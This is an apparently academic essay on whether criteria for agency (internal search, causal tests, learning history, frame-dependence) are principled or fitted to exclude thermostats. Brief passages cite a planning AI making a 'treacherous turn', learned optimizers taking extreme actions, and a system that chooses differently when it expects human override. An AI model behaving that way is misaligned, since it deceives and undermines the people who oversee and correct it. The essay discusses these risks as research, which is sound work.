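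It may be more promising to require a model. Conant and Ashby proved under broad conditions that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. If matching structure is enough for a model, the one-bit thermostat arguably has a tiny one, because its bit matches the wiring of the drive. A stricter criterion would require the system to predict the results of its options and choose by those predictions. This would exclude the homeostat and Nussbaum's controller, but also learners such as DQN, which Butlin counts as agents.

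But it would not exclude every trivial device. Suppose the repaired thermostat stores half the difference between the temperature changes in its two test minutes, which equals b, and uses this number to forecast the result of each command, as the two-option search thermostat does. With a reversed drive and a room at 17, the test takes the room to 16 and back to 17, so the device stores −1. It then forecasts 16 for "up" and 18 for "down", chooses "down", and reaches 20 three minutes later. It searches and uses a model it has learned from experience, while storing only one number about the world.

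Requiring open-ended learning would exclude all of these machines, because each only selects from a range of rules that its designer laid down. It would presumably also exclude *Stentor*, which has only a handful of responses. But open-ended learning is hard to define, and the number of possible behaviours is a poor guide to it. Ashby calculated that a man who used ten new patterns of behaviour every second for seventy years would need only 35 two-way switches to produce them all.

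Ashby also noted that the homeostat, unlike a living brain, usually loses its earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to start from scratch, whereas a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two. A requirement to retain earlier adaptations would exclude the homeostat as he built it. But a designer could meet that requirement by having the machine store the settings that worked and try those first.

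## When does a fixed policy count as adaptive?

The one-bit thermostat changes its policy only if we count its bit as part of the policy. We face the same choice with every learner. A deterministic learner always does the same thing after the same history, so it can be completely described by one unchanging function from everything it has sensed and done to its next action. (If the learner acts partly at random, the function gives probabilities of actions instead.) Under this description, DQN has a fixed policy even while it is training, and a rat presumably does too. A criterion that requires agents to change their policy is therefore unclear until we specify what counts as the policy and what counts as its input.

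### One rule or two

Let S be the target, T the room's temperature, and N the number of times so far that the gap between them has grown for two minutes in a row, counting afresh after each time. With +1 for the command "up" and −1 for "down", one formula gives every command of the one-bit thermostat:

u = (−1)^N × (the sign of S − T).

When someone connects the drive backwards and the room falls from 17 to 15 degrees, N goes from 0 to 1 and the command changes from "up" to "down". The formula stays the same, just as an ordinary thermostat's rule stays the same when the reading changes. But we can also describe the device as having two rules, "up when cold" and "down when cold", and a switch between them. On this description, the device has changed from one policy to the other. Both descriptions give the same command after every possible history, so no test of the device's behaviour can distinguish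 them.

A fixed policy can also be described as an adaptive one. An ordinary thermostat has one rule, but we can describe it as switching between two simpler policies, "always heat" when the room gets cold and "never heat" when the room is warm again. Under this description, the thermostat changes its policy partly because of its own heating.

Control engineers faced this question in the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many other definitions followed, which differed over what adapts, what it responds to, how quickly, and from whose viewpoint. Zadeh's *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963) held that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Abel and colleagues quote him as saying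 that what matters is what a system is adaptive to. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Adaptive stabilization* still describes a precise and universal definition as elusive.

B. R. Gaines's *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article that cites Zadeh, gives an example very close to the thermostat. Gaines describes an adaptive controller as an upper level that selects a policy from a set and a lower level that carries it out. Engineers at the time mostly worked with linear controllers, whose output is the error multiplied by a number called the gain. A relay gives the same full output, say 1 unit, whether the room is 1 degree too cold or 4, so when it is described as a linear controller, its gain falls from 1 to 1/4 as the error grows. Some engineers therefore classed relay control as "passively adaptive". If the set of policies also includes relays, the same controller uses a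 single policy throughout and does not adapt.

### Switching without end

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this point. They define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of actions, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. A basis is any set of such functions. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis after each history h. We can describe an agent λ as switching among the members if, for every history that can occur,

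λ(h) = σ(h)(h),

which means that the agent does whatever the chosen member would do. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that allow this description and do not contain the agent itself.

The proof starts by numbering the histories that can occur. One function copies the agent on the even-numbered histories and does something different on the odd-numbered ones, and another function does the reverse. A learning rule that always switches to the function that copies the agent on the current history reproduces the agent exactly. Using more functions, each copying the agent on a smaller share of the histories, gives further bases. Under this description, even a heater control stuck on "off" is continually changing its policy.

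Abel, Precup and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it never settles on one member of the basis for good. Whether an agent qualifies therefore depends on the basis. If we add the agent itself as a member, it no longer qualifies, because it counts as settled on that member. They accept this and conjecture that any definition of learning needs a similar reference point. But they deny that this makes the definition empty, because designers work with limited memory and computing power, and their designs usually suggest a basis. For a neural network, the obvious basis contains every possible setting of the weights, and the learning rule is the algorithm that adjusts them.

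An experiment illustrates the definition with ten versions of a small grid world, where at every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another version takes over. One learner always corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error, while another makes smaller and smaller corrections until it stops learning. The first learner earned more reward on average over 250 runs. The distinction between learners that continue and learners that stop explains this result if the basis is sensible. Under the odd-and-even basis, both learners switch forever, so the distinction can't explain why one earned more.

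### Four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues extend the argument from adaptivity to agency as a whole. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame. The boundary between a person and the surroundings may or may not include the person's stick, depending on the activity, and the boundary of a learning system could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we consider, and whether it has a meaningful goal depends on how we exclude trivial ones. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy that maps each situation to an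 action is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we count only changes in how it responds to the same situation.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames rigorously or proved the claim formally. The choice of boundary seems the least troubling. A thermostat alone and a thermostat together with its designer are different systems, so it is unsurprising if only one is an agent. The choice about adaptivity is more troubling because it can change whether a system counts as an agent even when the system and its behaviour stay the same.

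Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, a designer's blueprint affects which thermometer a factory produces, and the thermometer affects whether the readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, their algorithm labels the blueprint a decision, the thermometer a chance variable and the correctness of the readings a utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because it is now the last thing in the model that the designer tries to bring about.

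The same thermometer can therefore have any of the three labels. The models don't contradict each other, since all three are incomplete descriptions of one designer who wants correct readings. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, and that does respond to what users need.

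### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are matters of fact, one can be converted into the other by a rule, and people who use different frames will agree about whether two trains will collide.

Likewise, an ordinary thermostat with a reversed heater keeps cooling the room whatever we call its policy, while the one-bit device recovers. Gaines makes the same comparison between a simple servo, a device that uses feedback to follow a command, and a person who tracks a moving signal by hand. If we reverse the sign of the input, the servo starts to oscillate, but the person reverses their response in less than half a second. Gaines calls both adaptive, and so has to distinguish them by calling only the person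 "closed-loop adaptive".

The comparison with velocity is limited, because physics has no best frame for velocity, while some frames for adaptivity are plainly worse than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their power to predict or explain. The odd-and-even description fails this test, since we have to know what the thermostat will do before we can say what either of its supposed policies is. The description with two rules and a switch does help us predict. If the one-bit thermostat has just responded to 17 degrees with "down", we can expect the same response at 18 without going through its whole history. Predictive power still depends partly on the observer's prior assumptions, as it does when we compare agent and device descriptions, but it is hard to think of reasonable assumptions that would favour the odd-and-even description.

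Everitt proposes separating inputs from mechanisms by looking at repeated rounds, which works well once we have decided how long a round is. If each minute is a round for the one-bit thermostat, its bit carries over from one round to the next, and reversing the drive changes the thermostat's rule. If a round is a whole winter and someone resets the bit every autumn, the thermostat starts each round in the same state. It then applies the same function to that winter's readings whichever way the drive is connected, so it never adapts.

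By the same reasoning, people never adapt if a round lasts a lifetime. We can't use rounds in which nothing adapts to distinguish between systems, which is a reason to choose rounds shorter than the memory of the system we are testing. This reason isn't specific to thermostats. It also leaves many possible lengths, and a system may adapt at some lengths and not at others.

Gaines describes a test, based on a 1959 note by Martens, that avoids dividing the system into a policy and its inputs. The experimenter picks two tasks that no system could both do well from the start, and checks whether the system comes to do well at whichever one it keeps getting. Suppose each attempt begins at 17 degrees, and the task is to reach 20 without the gap ever growing. The drive is normal in one task and reversed in the other. Nothing distinguishes the two before the first command, so any deterministic controller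 will get that command wrong in one of them. If it gets the first command right in each task after practising that task, its response to the same starting situation has changed, however we describe its policy. The one-bit thermostat passes, provided nobody resets its bit between attempts, and the ordinary one fails.

A fixed policy can count as adaptive only if its tasks conflict. A thermostat handles both a weak heater and a strong one with the same rule. Gaines calls a controller that is always suited to all its tasks very good but static. Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as doing well. Gaines thinks much of the early controversy over the word "adaptive" arose because engineers made these choices differently without saying so.

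### Frozen weights, changing context

All this matters for trained networks because Kenton and colleagues generally exclude frozen policies from agency, on the ground that they won't adapt to a change in what their actions do. That is true of a network that sees only the present situation. But many networks also receive a context, which can include their earlier observations, actions and rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) writes such a policy as

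π_θ(a | o, C), with θ fixed,

the probability of action a given the observation o and the context C. The weights θ stay the same, so the network can adapt only through C. This is the fixed function of history again, except that here it is how engineers actually build the system.

A network of this kind can run a learning algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove that a simplified transformer block with suitable weights can carry out SARSA using only the record in its context. SARSA is closely related to the method DQN uses to correct its estimates. Liang and Lai also trained networks to imitate such an algorithm on small random problems. The trained weights had the structure used in the proof, and the networks did well on new problems.

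It is less clear how much networks learn from context when they weren't trained to imitate a particular algorithm. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one possibility, that the network identifies which training task the new one resembles and acts as if it were facing that task. It would then be choosing between rules it already has, like the one-bit thermostat. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that recognition can't be the whole explanation, because performance improves as the context grows even on tasks very unlike those in training. Recognition and learning could each make a network respond differently when its actions have different effects, as the causal definition requires.

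### Changed rewards and changed robots

*S1CogBench* (2026) tests trained models on psychological experiments, including a task with two options where the better one switches from time to time. The models answer separate requests, so they presumably learn of earlier rewards through the context and not through new weights. The model Jev chose the better option 36.7% of the time in the first five trials after a switch and 85.0% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Intern improved from 42.0% to 91.3%, and Nox from 55.3% to 82.7%. Four other models reached only 43% to 55% in the later trials.

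An eighth model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials because the probability it gave to that arm varied between 0.56 and 0.93 and never fell below one half. Minitaur therefore counts as responding to something if the variable in our causal model is its probability, but not if the variable is its choice.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, on a task with two options. One was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates were swapped at trial 50. Centaur's response to the swap varied from run to run, and in some runs it didn't respond at all, although its training data included a similar task. A simple model of people's tendency to repeat their choices also predicted human behaviour in this task reasonably well. A system can therefore predict people who adapt fairly well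 without adapting itself.

Robots are a closer parallel to the reversed heater because the effect of a command can change. In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026), the effect depended on which controller turned the command into forces. Training on actions relabelled for different controllers lowered the success rate from 0.24 to 0.15, because the data then contained conflicting actions with nothing to show which controller each was for. When the policy also received a record of behaviour under the current controller, success rose to 0.47. With records of the robot moving through empty space, success stayed at 0.30 however long the records were, because they did not show what happened when the robot touched something. The mouse on the ice needed repeated trials for a similar reason, since a policy can adapt only to differences that show up in its input.

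The policy in *LocoFormer* (2025) controls walking robots with many kinds of bodies, including some unlike any in its training. Earlier policies of this type kept a few hundred milliseconds of experience in context, while LocoFormer's context is far longer and includes earlier trials. When the researchers varied conditions twice as much as in training, the policy kept adjusting its behaviour over several seconds.

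Language models can adapt in this way across whole tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared changing the context, the weights, and both, using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four benchmarks. Of the methods used alone, retaining experience in the context gave the largest gain, but it also made the model more likely to skip checks that a particular task needed. Further reinforcement learning of the weights helped restore those checks.

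### What "frozen" leaves open

These experiments do not contradict Kenton and colleagues' definition, but they show that frozen weights are a poor reason to conclude that a network is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues' own example of repeated rounds, a bandit algorithm, supports this point. The algorithm's code is the same in every round, and only its stored record differs. Similarly, a network that reads its earlier trials in its context keeps the same weights while the context changes. If one trial counts as a round, Jev's policy changes when the better arm does. If an entire context counts as a round, Jev has a single fixed policy, but so does the bandit algorithm if its entire run counts as a round.

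The formal test is harder to pass, because a decision rule must also stop responding when the system's actions have no effect. None of these experiments tested that directly. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) comes closest. In one of its tasks, options X and Y each gave a reward about a quarter of the time, so the choice did not affect the chance of a reward. DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always chose X first, and early rewards then kept them choosing it, with stubbornness scores between 0.90 and 0.97 in one setting. People chose each option about half the time on average.

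These models lost no reward by staying with X, so it wasn't a mistake. But if rewards shape choices that can't affect those rewards, the models may have the same weakness as the one-bit thermostat with a dead drive. An experimenter could test this by raising and lowering the reward rate for both options together and checking whether the models' eventual choices change. When one option was clearly better, the same models settled on it and seldom checked the other, so they would have trouble noticing if the other later became better.

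Whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive also depends on what is included in the system. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes adaptation stored in the context, in an external object that the system keeps, and in the weights. A language model with frozen weights can change its approach from task to task if it saves notes after each task and reads them before the next. If its operator deletes the notes and starts every task with an empty context, the model can still adapt within a task, but it starts each one with the same policy.

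## Are the thresholds principled or fitted to exclude the thermostat?

A language model whose operator deletes its notes is hard to classify as fixed or adaptive, and the other criteria also have hard cases. The table below applies each criterion to eight systems. A question mark means that the evidence or the criterion does not settle the case. The two causal columns use Kenton and colleagues' test, which is whether a system's policy would change if its actions had different effects. One column applies the test to the system alone, and the other to the system together with the design, training or evolution that produced it.

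| System | Internal search | Agent description fits better | Causal test, system alone | Causal test, with creation process | Dretske's learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | ? | No | Yes | No |
| Two-option search thermostat | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | No |
| One-bit adaptive thermostat | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Plant | ? | ? | ? | Yes | No |
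| AlphaGo's policy network | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen language model in use | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The bottle cap's "no" for an agent description assumes that the observer has also seen it fail to fit other bottles.)

Thirteen of the 40 cells are open, including three of the five for a frozen language model, probably the system on the list that people most want to classify. Every row has a "yes" in the creation process column, so that column is not useful as a threshold for things that people made or that evolved.

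No two of the other four columns agree on every row. The most instructive disagreement is about AlphaGo's policy network. Suppose a Go tournament changes its rules so that the player with less territory wins. The network's only input is the board, and its weights are frozen, so it will go on surrounding territory and lose. The agent description, which predicts the network's moves from the goal of winning, works very well under the old rules but will work badly under the new ones. The causal test correctly shows that the network's policy does not depend on what now counts as winning. Someone trying to beat the network at ordinary Go therefore needs the agent description, but using the network in a new game requires the causal test.

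The one-bit thermostat is a hard case for Dretske. After someone reverses its drive, the state that registers cold comes to cause the command "down" because "up" had made the room colder, much as the rat learned to press a lever because pressing brought food. But a designer built both connections in advance, and the results of the device's commands only selected one of them. Dretske's conditions don't settle whether this kind of selection is enough.

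### The charge of gerrymandering

The suspicion that these thresholds are gerrymandered can be put as an argument:

1. People chose these criteria in order to exclude thermostats.
2. Nothing else supports the criteria.
3. Trivial changes to a thermostat let it pass them.
4. So the line that the criteria draw between agents and everything else is arbitrary.

The table gives some initial support to the suspicion that the thresholds were fitted. If we leave aside its creation process, the ordinary thermostat gets a plain "no" in three columns and is undecided in the fourth, while the columns disagree about much of the rest. Criteria fitted to a single case would produce a pattern like this, but so would criteria devised for different purposes, because an ordinary thermostat is so simple that almost any extra requirement excludes it. For the same reason, excluding thermostats is only weak evidence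 in a criterion's favor.

The papers that propose these thresholds mostly contradict the claim that they were chosen to exclude the thermostat. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their definition with bottle caps and bricks, but they care about distinguishing neural networks that optimize, such as ones that plan, from those that are only products of optimization, as image classifiers generally are. They worried that training could unintentionally produce a powerful optimizer, which might then take extreme actions outside its intended task. Orseau and colleagues start from the contrast between planets, which people understand more easily in terms of mechanisms, and animals, which people understand more easily in terms of goals. They place the thermostat on the boundary rather than excluding it.

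Kenton and colleagues wanted a way to find agents by experiment, because AI safety researchers often just assume which parts of a system are agents. Their main contrast is between a firm that sets prices and a rock that blocks a pipe. They discuss thermostats later, alongside trained policies, as borderline cases for a definition they have already stated. Dretske comes closest to fitting a threshold to exclude the thermostat, since his argument contrasts it with a rat. But he was trying to explain how the meaning of a thought can affect what a body does, a problem that doesn't depend on thermostats.

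### Four tests

Whatever its authors' motives, a criterion with nothing to support it except its verdict on thermostats should do badly on four tests:

- Is there a reason for it that does not depend on thermostats?
- Does it give sensible verdicts on other cases?
- Do its verdicts stay the same if we describe the same system differently?
- Does it help us predict things that we would miss if we counted every feedback controller as an agent?

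Requiring internal search has an independent rationale, the hope that search explains why some systems stay competent in unfamiliar conditions, but one of the paper's authors had low confidence in it. The criterion also handles other cases poorly, since it admits the two-option thermostat and has trouble with people who act from habit. It also depends on how the program is written. If a programmer simplified the two-option thermostat's code by replacing its comparison of forecasts with the ordinary switching rule, the device would stop being an optimizer even though it behaved the same way. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* argues more broadly that a robot built on one mental strategy can probably emulate a robot built on another, so knowing which strategy a robot uses may not help much in predicting its behavior.

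The search criterion does better on prediction. Demski argues in the same post that a system that plans could make what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, behaving well until it calculates that it can get away with behaving badly. A powerful controller that does not plan might also do severe harm, but not in this way. Search also uses processing power, so limiting that power might in principle prevent it. Demski adds that nobody has such a safeguard, and that it might miss a system that steers by a model of the world without searching.

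The comparison of descriptions is almost the reverse. There is a good independent reason for it, because it explains why we talk about what animals want but not about what planets want. It is also the only criterion directly about prediction, and Bennett thinks that talk of goals can allow a kind of prediction that is otherwise unavailable. Its results are sensible for AlphaGo's network and less so for a mouse with only two ways to go. But it does badly when we change the description, because whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on the observer's assumptions. This makes the criterion no use to someone who wants a fixed boundary.

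The causal test has the strongest independent support, because we can accept that agents act for the sake of effects without a view about thermostats. The test works well for the rock and the recommender system but badly for the man who could never be persuaded that his switch cools the room. Abel and colleagues are right that the result depends on what we count as a change of policy, but a test with two conflicting tasks avoids much of this problem.

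The test also supports predictions that a lower threshold would not. Kenton and colleagues consider a system whose decisions a human can override. If the system's decision rule depends on how the overriding works, the system will choose differently when it expects to be overridden. A thermostat sends the same command at the same reading even if the occupant has disconnected the heater. A threshold that counted both systems as agents because they pursue a target through feedback would obscure this difference, which matters to anyone who may need to correct them.

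Mistakes about which parts of a system are agents can also lead to wrong conclusions about its incentives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned an earlier method of working out incentives, using the example of a system with two learning components, an actor and a critic. The method wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward if only the critic is treated as an agent, which seems reasonable because the actor just follows the critic's evaluations. The causal test avoids this mistake by identifying both components as agents.

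Dretske's requirement passes the first test, because an explanation of meaning should not have to assume an engineer who already has meaningful thoughts. But what it implies about a newly formed replica of a person is hard to accept, and it admits image classifiers that nobody would call agents on other grounds. It has the advantage that a system's history does not change when we redescribe it, though we can still argue, as with the one-bit thermostat, about whether a given history counts as learning. The requirement is weakest on prediction, because two systems with the same connections will do the same thing in the same circumstances, even if one learned its connections and the other started with them. Their histories may be a clue to whether they will go on learning, but we can check that directly with the causal test.

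So the criteria do have other support, although it is much better for the causal test than for search.

### How easily a thermostat can pass

The claim that trivial changes let a thermostat pass is largely true. Two stored forecasts are enough to meet the search criterion, and one extra bit with an hourly check is enough to pass the causal test under steady conditions. The verdict on the agent description can change without any change to the thermostat.

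The line isn't arbitrary just because very simple devices can cross it. A light switch stores one bit of information, so it is a very small memory, but that doesn't make the concept of memory arbitrary. A property can be easy to build and still be real and useful to know about. These easy passes do show that the properties don't add up to everything people mean when they call something an agent. The causal test, for example, doesn't separate people and animals from household devices, because a one-bit thermostat passes it.

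Some devices meet the criteria easily, which counts against the claim that people designed the criteria to exclude thermostats. The criteria exclude fixed rules, and a thermostat need not follow one. *EcoNet* (2025) describes a planning system for household energy that includes a "Thermostat Agent". In one trial, the agent started with no information about how its house warms and cools. By day 40, it was keeping the room as close to the target as it did in an otherwise identical trial where it did not have to learn this. The trial repeated the same 24 hours of data every day, so the task was easier than in most real houses. Still, if the heater had cooled the house from the first day, the same procedure would presumably have learned that instead. The agent does what the causal criterion requires, so it would be strange to call it a counterexample because it controls a heater.

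The argument that the thresholds were fitted to exclude the thermostat is therefore wrong about the causal test and only partly right about the others. It is strongest where someone has to set a number or a list by hand, as with the extra penalty that Orseau and colleagues propose for complex goals.

### "No magic moment"

Another objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that there may be no reason to set a threshold at all, because nothing in nature corresponds to one. Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat that keeps gaining abilities becomes a real believer.

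He argues that a simple thermostat's states fit almost any surroundings, while a more complex system's states fit fewer. If someone secretly moved a sufficiently complex system to a different environment, it would register the difference and its states would change to match. This ability grows gradually as the system becomes more complex, and no single addition creates it.

Dennett also readily applies the intentional strategy at the lower end of the scale. It works for clams, which keep their shells shut for as long as they "believe" there is danger. Gardeners who live with late spring storms can use it to choose apple trees that are cautious about "concluding" that spring has come. It even worked for an electrician protecting Dennett's water pump, who explained that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best one.

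Without any threshold, lightning would count as an agent, because its behaviour can be successfully predicted from goals. Dennett avoids this by requiring such predictions to be reliable and numerous, but both are matters of degree, so he still needs to explain why a person is so much further along the scale than a lightning bolt. His account of complex systems suggests that part of the answer is that they respond when their surroundings change. This is close to the causal criterion, although a system could register a change without altering its policy.

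Other writers, including MacDermott and colleagues, also treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski imagines a measure of "control power" that would be very low for bottle caps and high for thermostat-like things with complicated feedback loops, whether or not they search. He would rather study the various distinctions separately and ask what each means for safety, and he does not think there is one true distinction to find.

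This seems right about the underlying facts. The devices discussed so far form a series much like Dennett's, from the two-line rule to the Thermostat Agent, and none of the steps looks like the beginning of agency. But a cut-off can be useful even where there is no sharp line. The risk of a car crash rises smoothly with the driver's blood alcohol, with no jump at 0.5 grams per litre, yet many European countries use that figure as the legal limit for most drivers, and several set a lower one for new drivers. A limit of 0.6 might have worked nearly as well, but a limit based on something unrelated to crashes, such as the colour of the driver's coat, would not.

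A cut-off for agency can be reasonable in the same way if someone first says what it is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a recommender system is manipulating its users has good reason to ask whether its policy would change if users reacted differently, and can decide how large a change matters. An engineer comparing thermostats can say that they all "want" the room at 68 degrees without needing a cut-off. The two could draw different lines without contradicting each other, unless each claimed to have found the one place where agency begins.

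### Two recent definitions

New definitions of agency continue to exclude thermostats. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, propose three minimal conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone who has to decide whether to walk to campus. If there is a 0.8 chance of rain, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth 5, the expected utility of walking is

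0.8 × (−10 + 5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3,

and the person should take the bus if it scores higher.

Adlam and colleagues know that a standard textbook classes the thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", and they don't call this a mistake. Their stated purpose is to find out whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, so their threshold excludes thermostats, along with cells and memories. Theories that base the mind or free will on quantum physics depend on the answer.

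They also have a physical reason for the line. To compare two actions, a system has to run its model of the situation twice, which requires two copies of the same information. Ordinary computers copy information freely. But quantum operations are linear, so what a machine does to a combination of two states follows from what it does to each of them. Suppose a machine correctly copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. Given the combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, it must produce

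a|00⟩ + b|11⟩,

whereas two real copies would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

These are equal only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Adlam and colleagues also prove that even if the system had unlimited copies and could simulate both actions, no quantum operation could reliably carry out whichever one turned out better.

A purely quantum system can apply one rule to an input exactly, but it can compare the results of several options only imperfectly. This sharp difference is an independent reason to separate the ordinary thermostat's processing from the two-option thermostat's, even though the two devices control a room identically. But real thermostats are not purely quantum systems, and Adlam and colleagues concede that for ordinary systems the distinction comes in degrees.

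They also consider the objection that a system could look up the best action in a table. They reply that in a complex environment the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, so a successful system must in effect work out the consequences of its actions. This is a good reason to expect systems that cope with complex environments to have models. It does not apply to a thermostat, whose table needs only two entries, and it does not exclude very simple devices. A thermostat that measures what its heater does, forecasts the result of each command and picks the better command seems to meet all three conditions.

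The other definition comes from work on personal AI assistants that stay with their users all day. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have five things, each at least in part: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, an appraisal of what matters, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that can lead to revision. Ferreira's thermostat meets some of these requirements. Its set point counts as a minimal mandate, because whoever sets it gives the device a task and can change that task. Its feedback counts in part, because it senses the effects of its own switching. It fails because it does not appraise anything, so Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" and not an agent.

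There is a separate reason for requiring appraisal. Ferreira imagines an assistant that simultaneously notices a critical warning at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should normally come first, but the messages should take priority if they report that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant that can't judge which should come first will be a nuisance or worse, however well it carries out instructions.

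Ferreira's criteria look more fitted to exclude the thermostat than the older ones do. Ferreira opens the theoretical part of the paper by stating that a thermostat reacts without being an agent, well before giving the formal definition. To count as appraisal, an evaluation must then draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input, and it must weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. Ferreira adds that comparing an input with a stored threshold, as a thermostat does, meets neither condition. But the same conditions also exclude a chatbot with no memory between conversations, and they admit a chat assistant whose memories affect what it brings up and which weighs the effects of an action before taking it.

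They may also admit the two-option thermostat. It draws on stored forecasts of what each command would do, and Ferreira lists a behaviour's expected consequences among the things an evaluation can draw on. It also weighs a miss of 3 degrees more heavily than a miss of 1, but the definition gives no way to tell whether that counts as weighing how much the situation matters.

Ferreira could have given a better reason for excluding the ordinary thermostat. The paper observes that nothing that happens to a thermostat changes how it behaves next time, so its feedback counts only in part. Requiring full feedback would have excluded the ordinary thermostat on much the same grounds as the causal test does, without a special clause about stored thresholds. The one-bit thermostat would have met that requirement.
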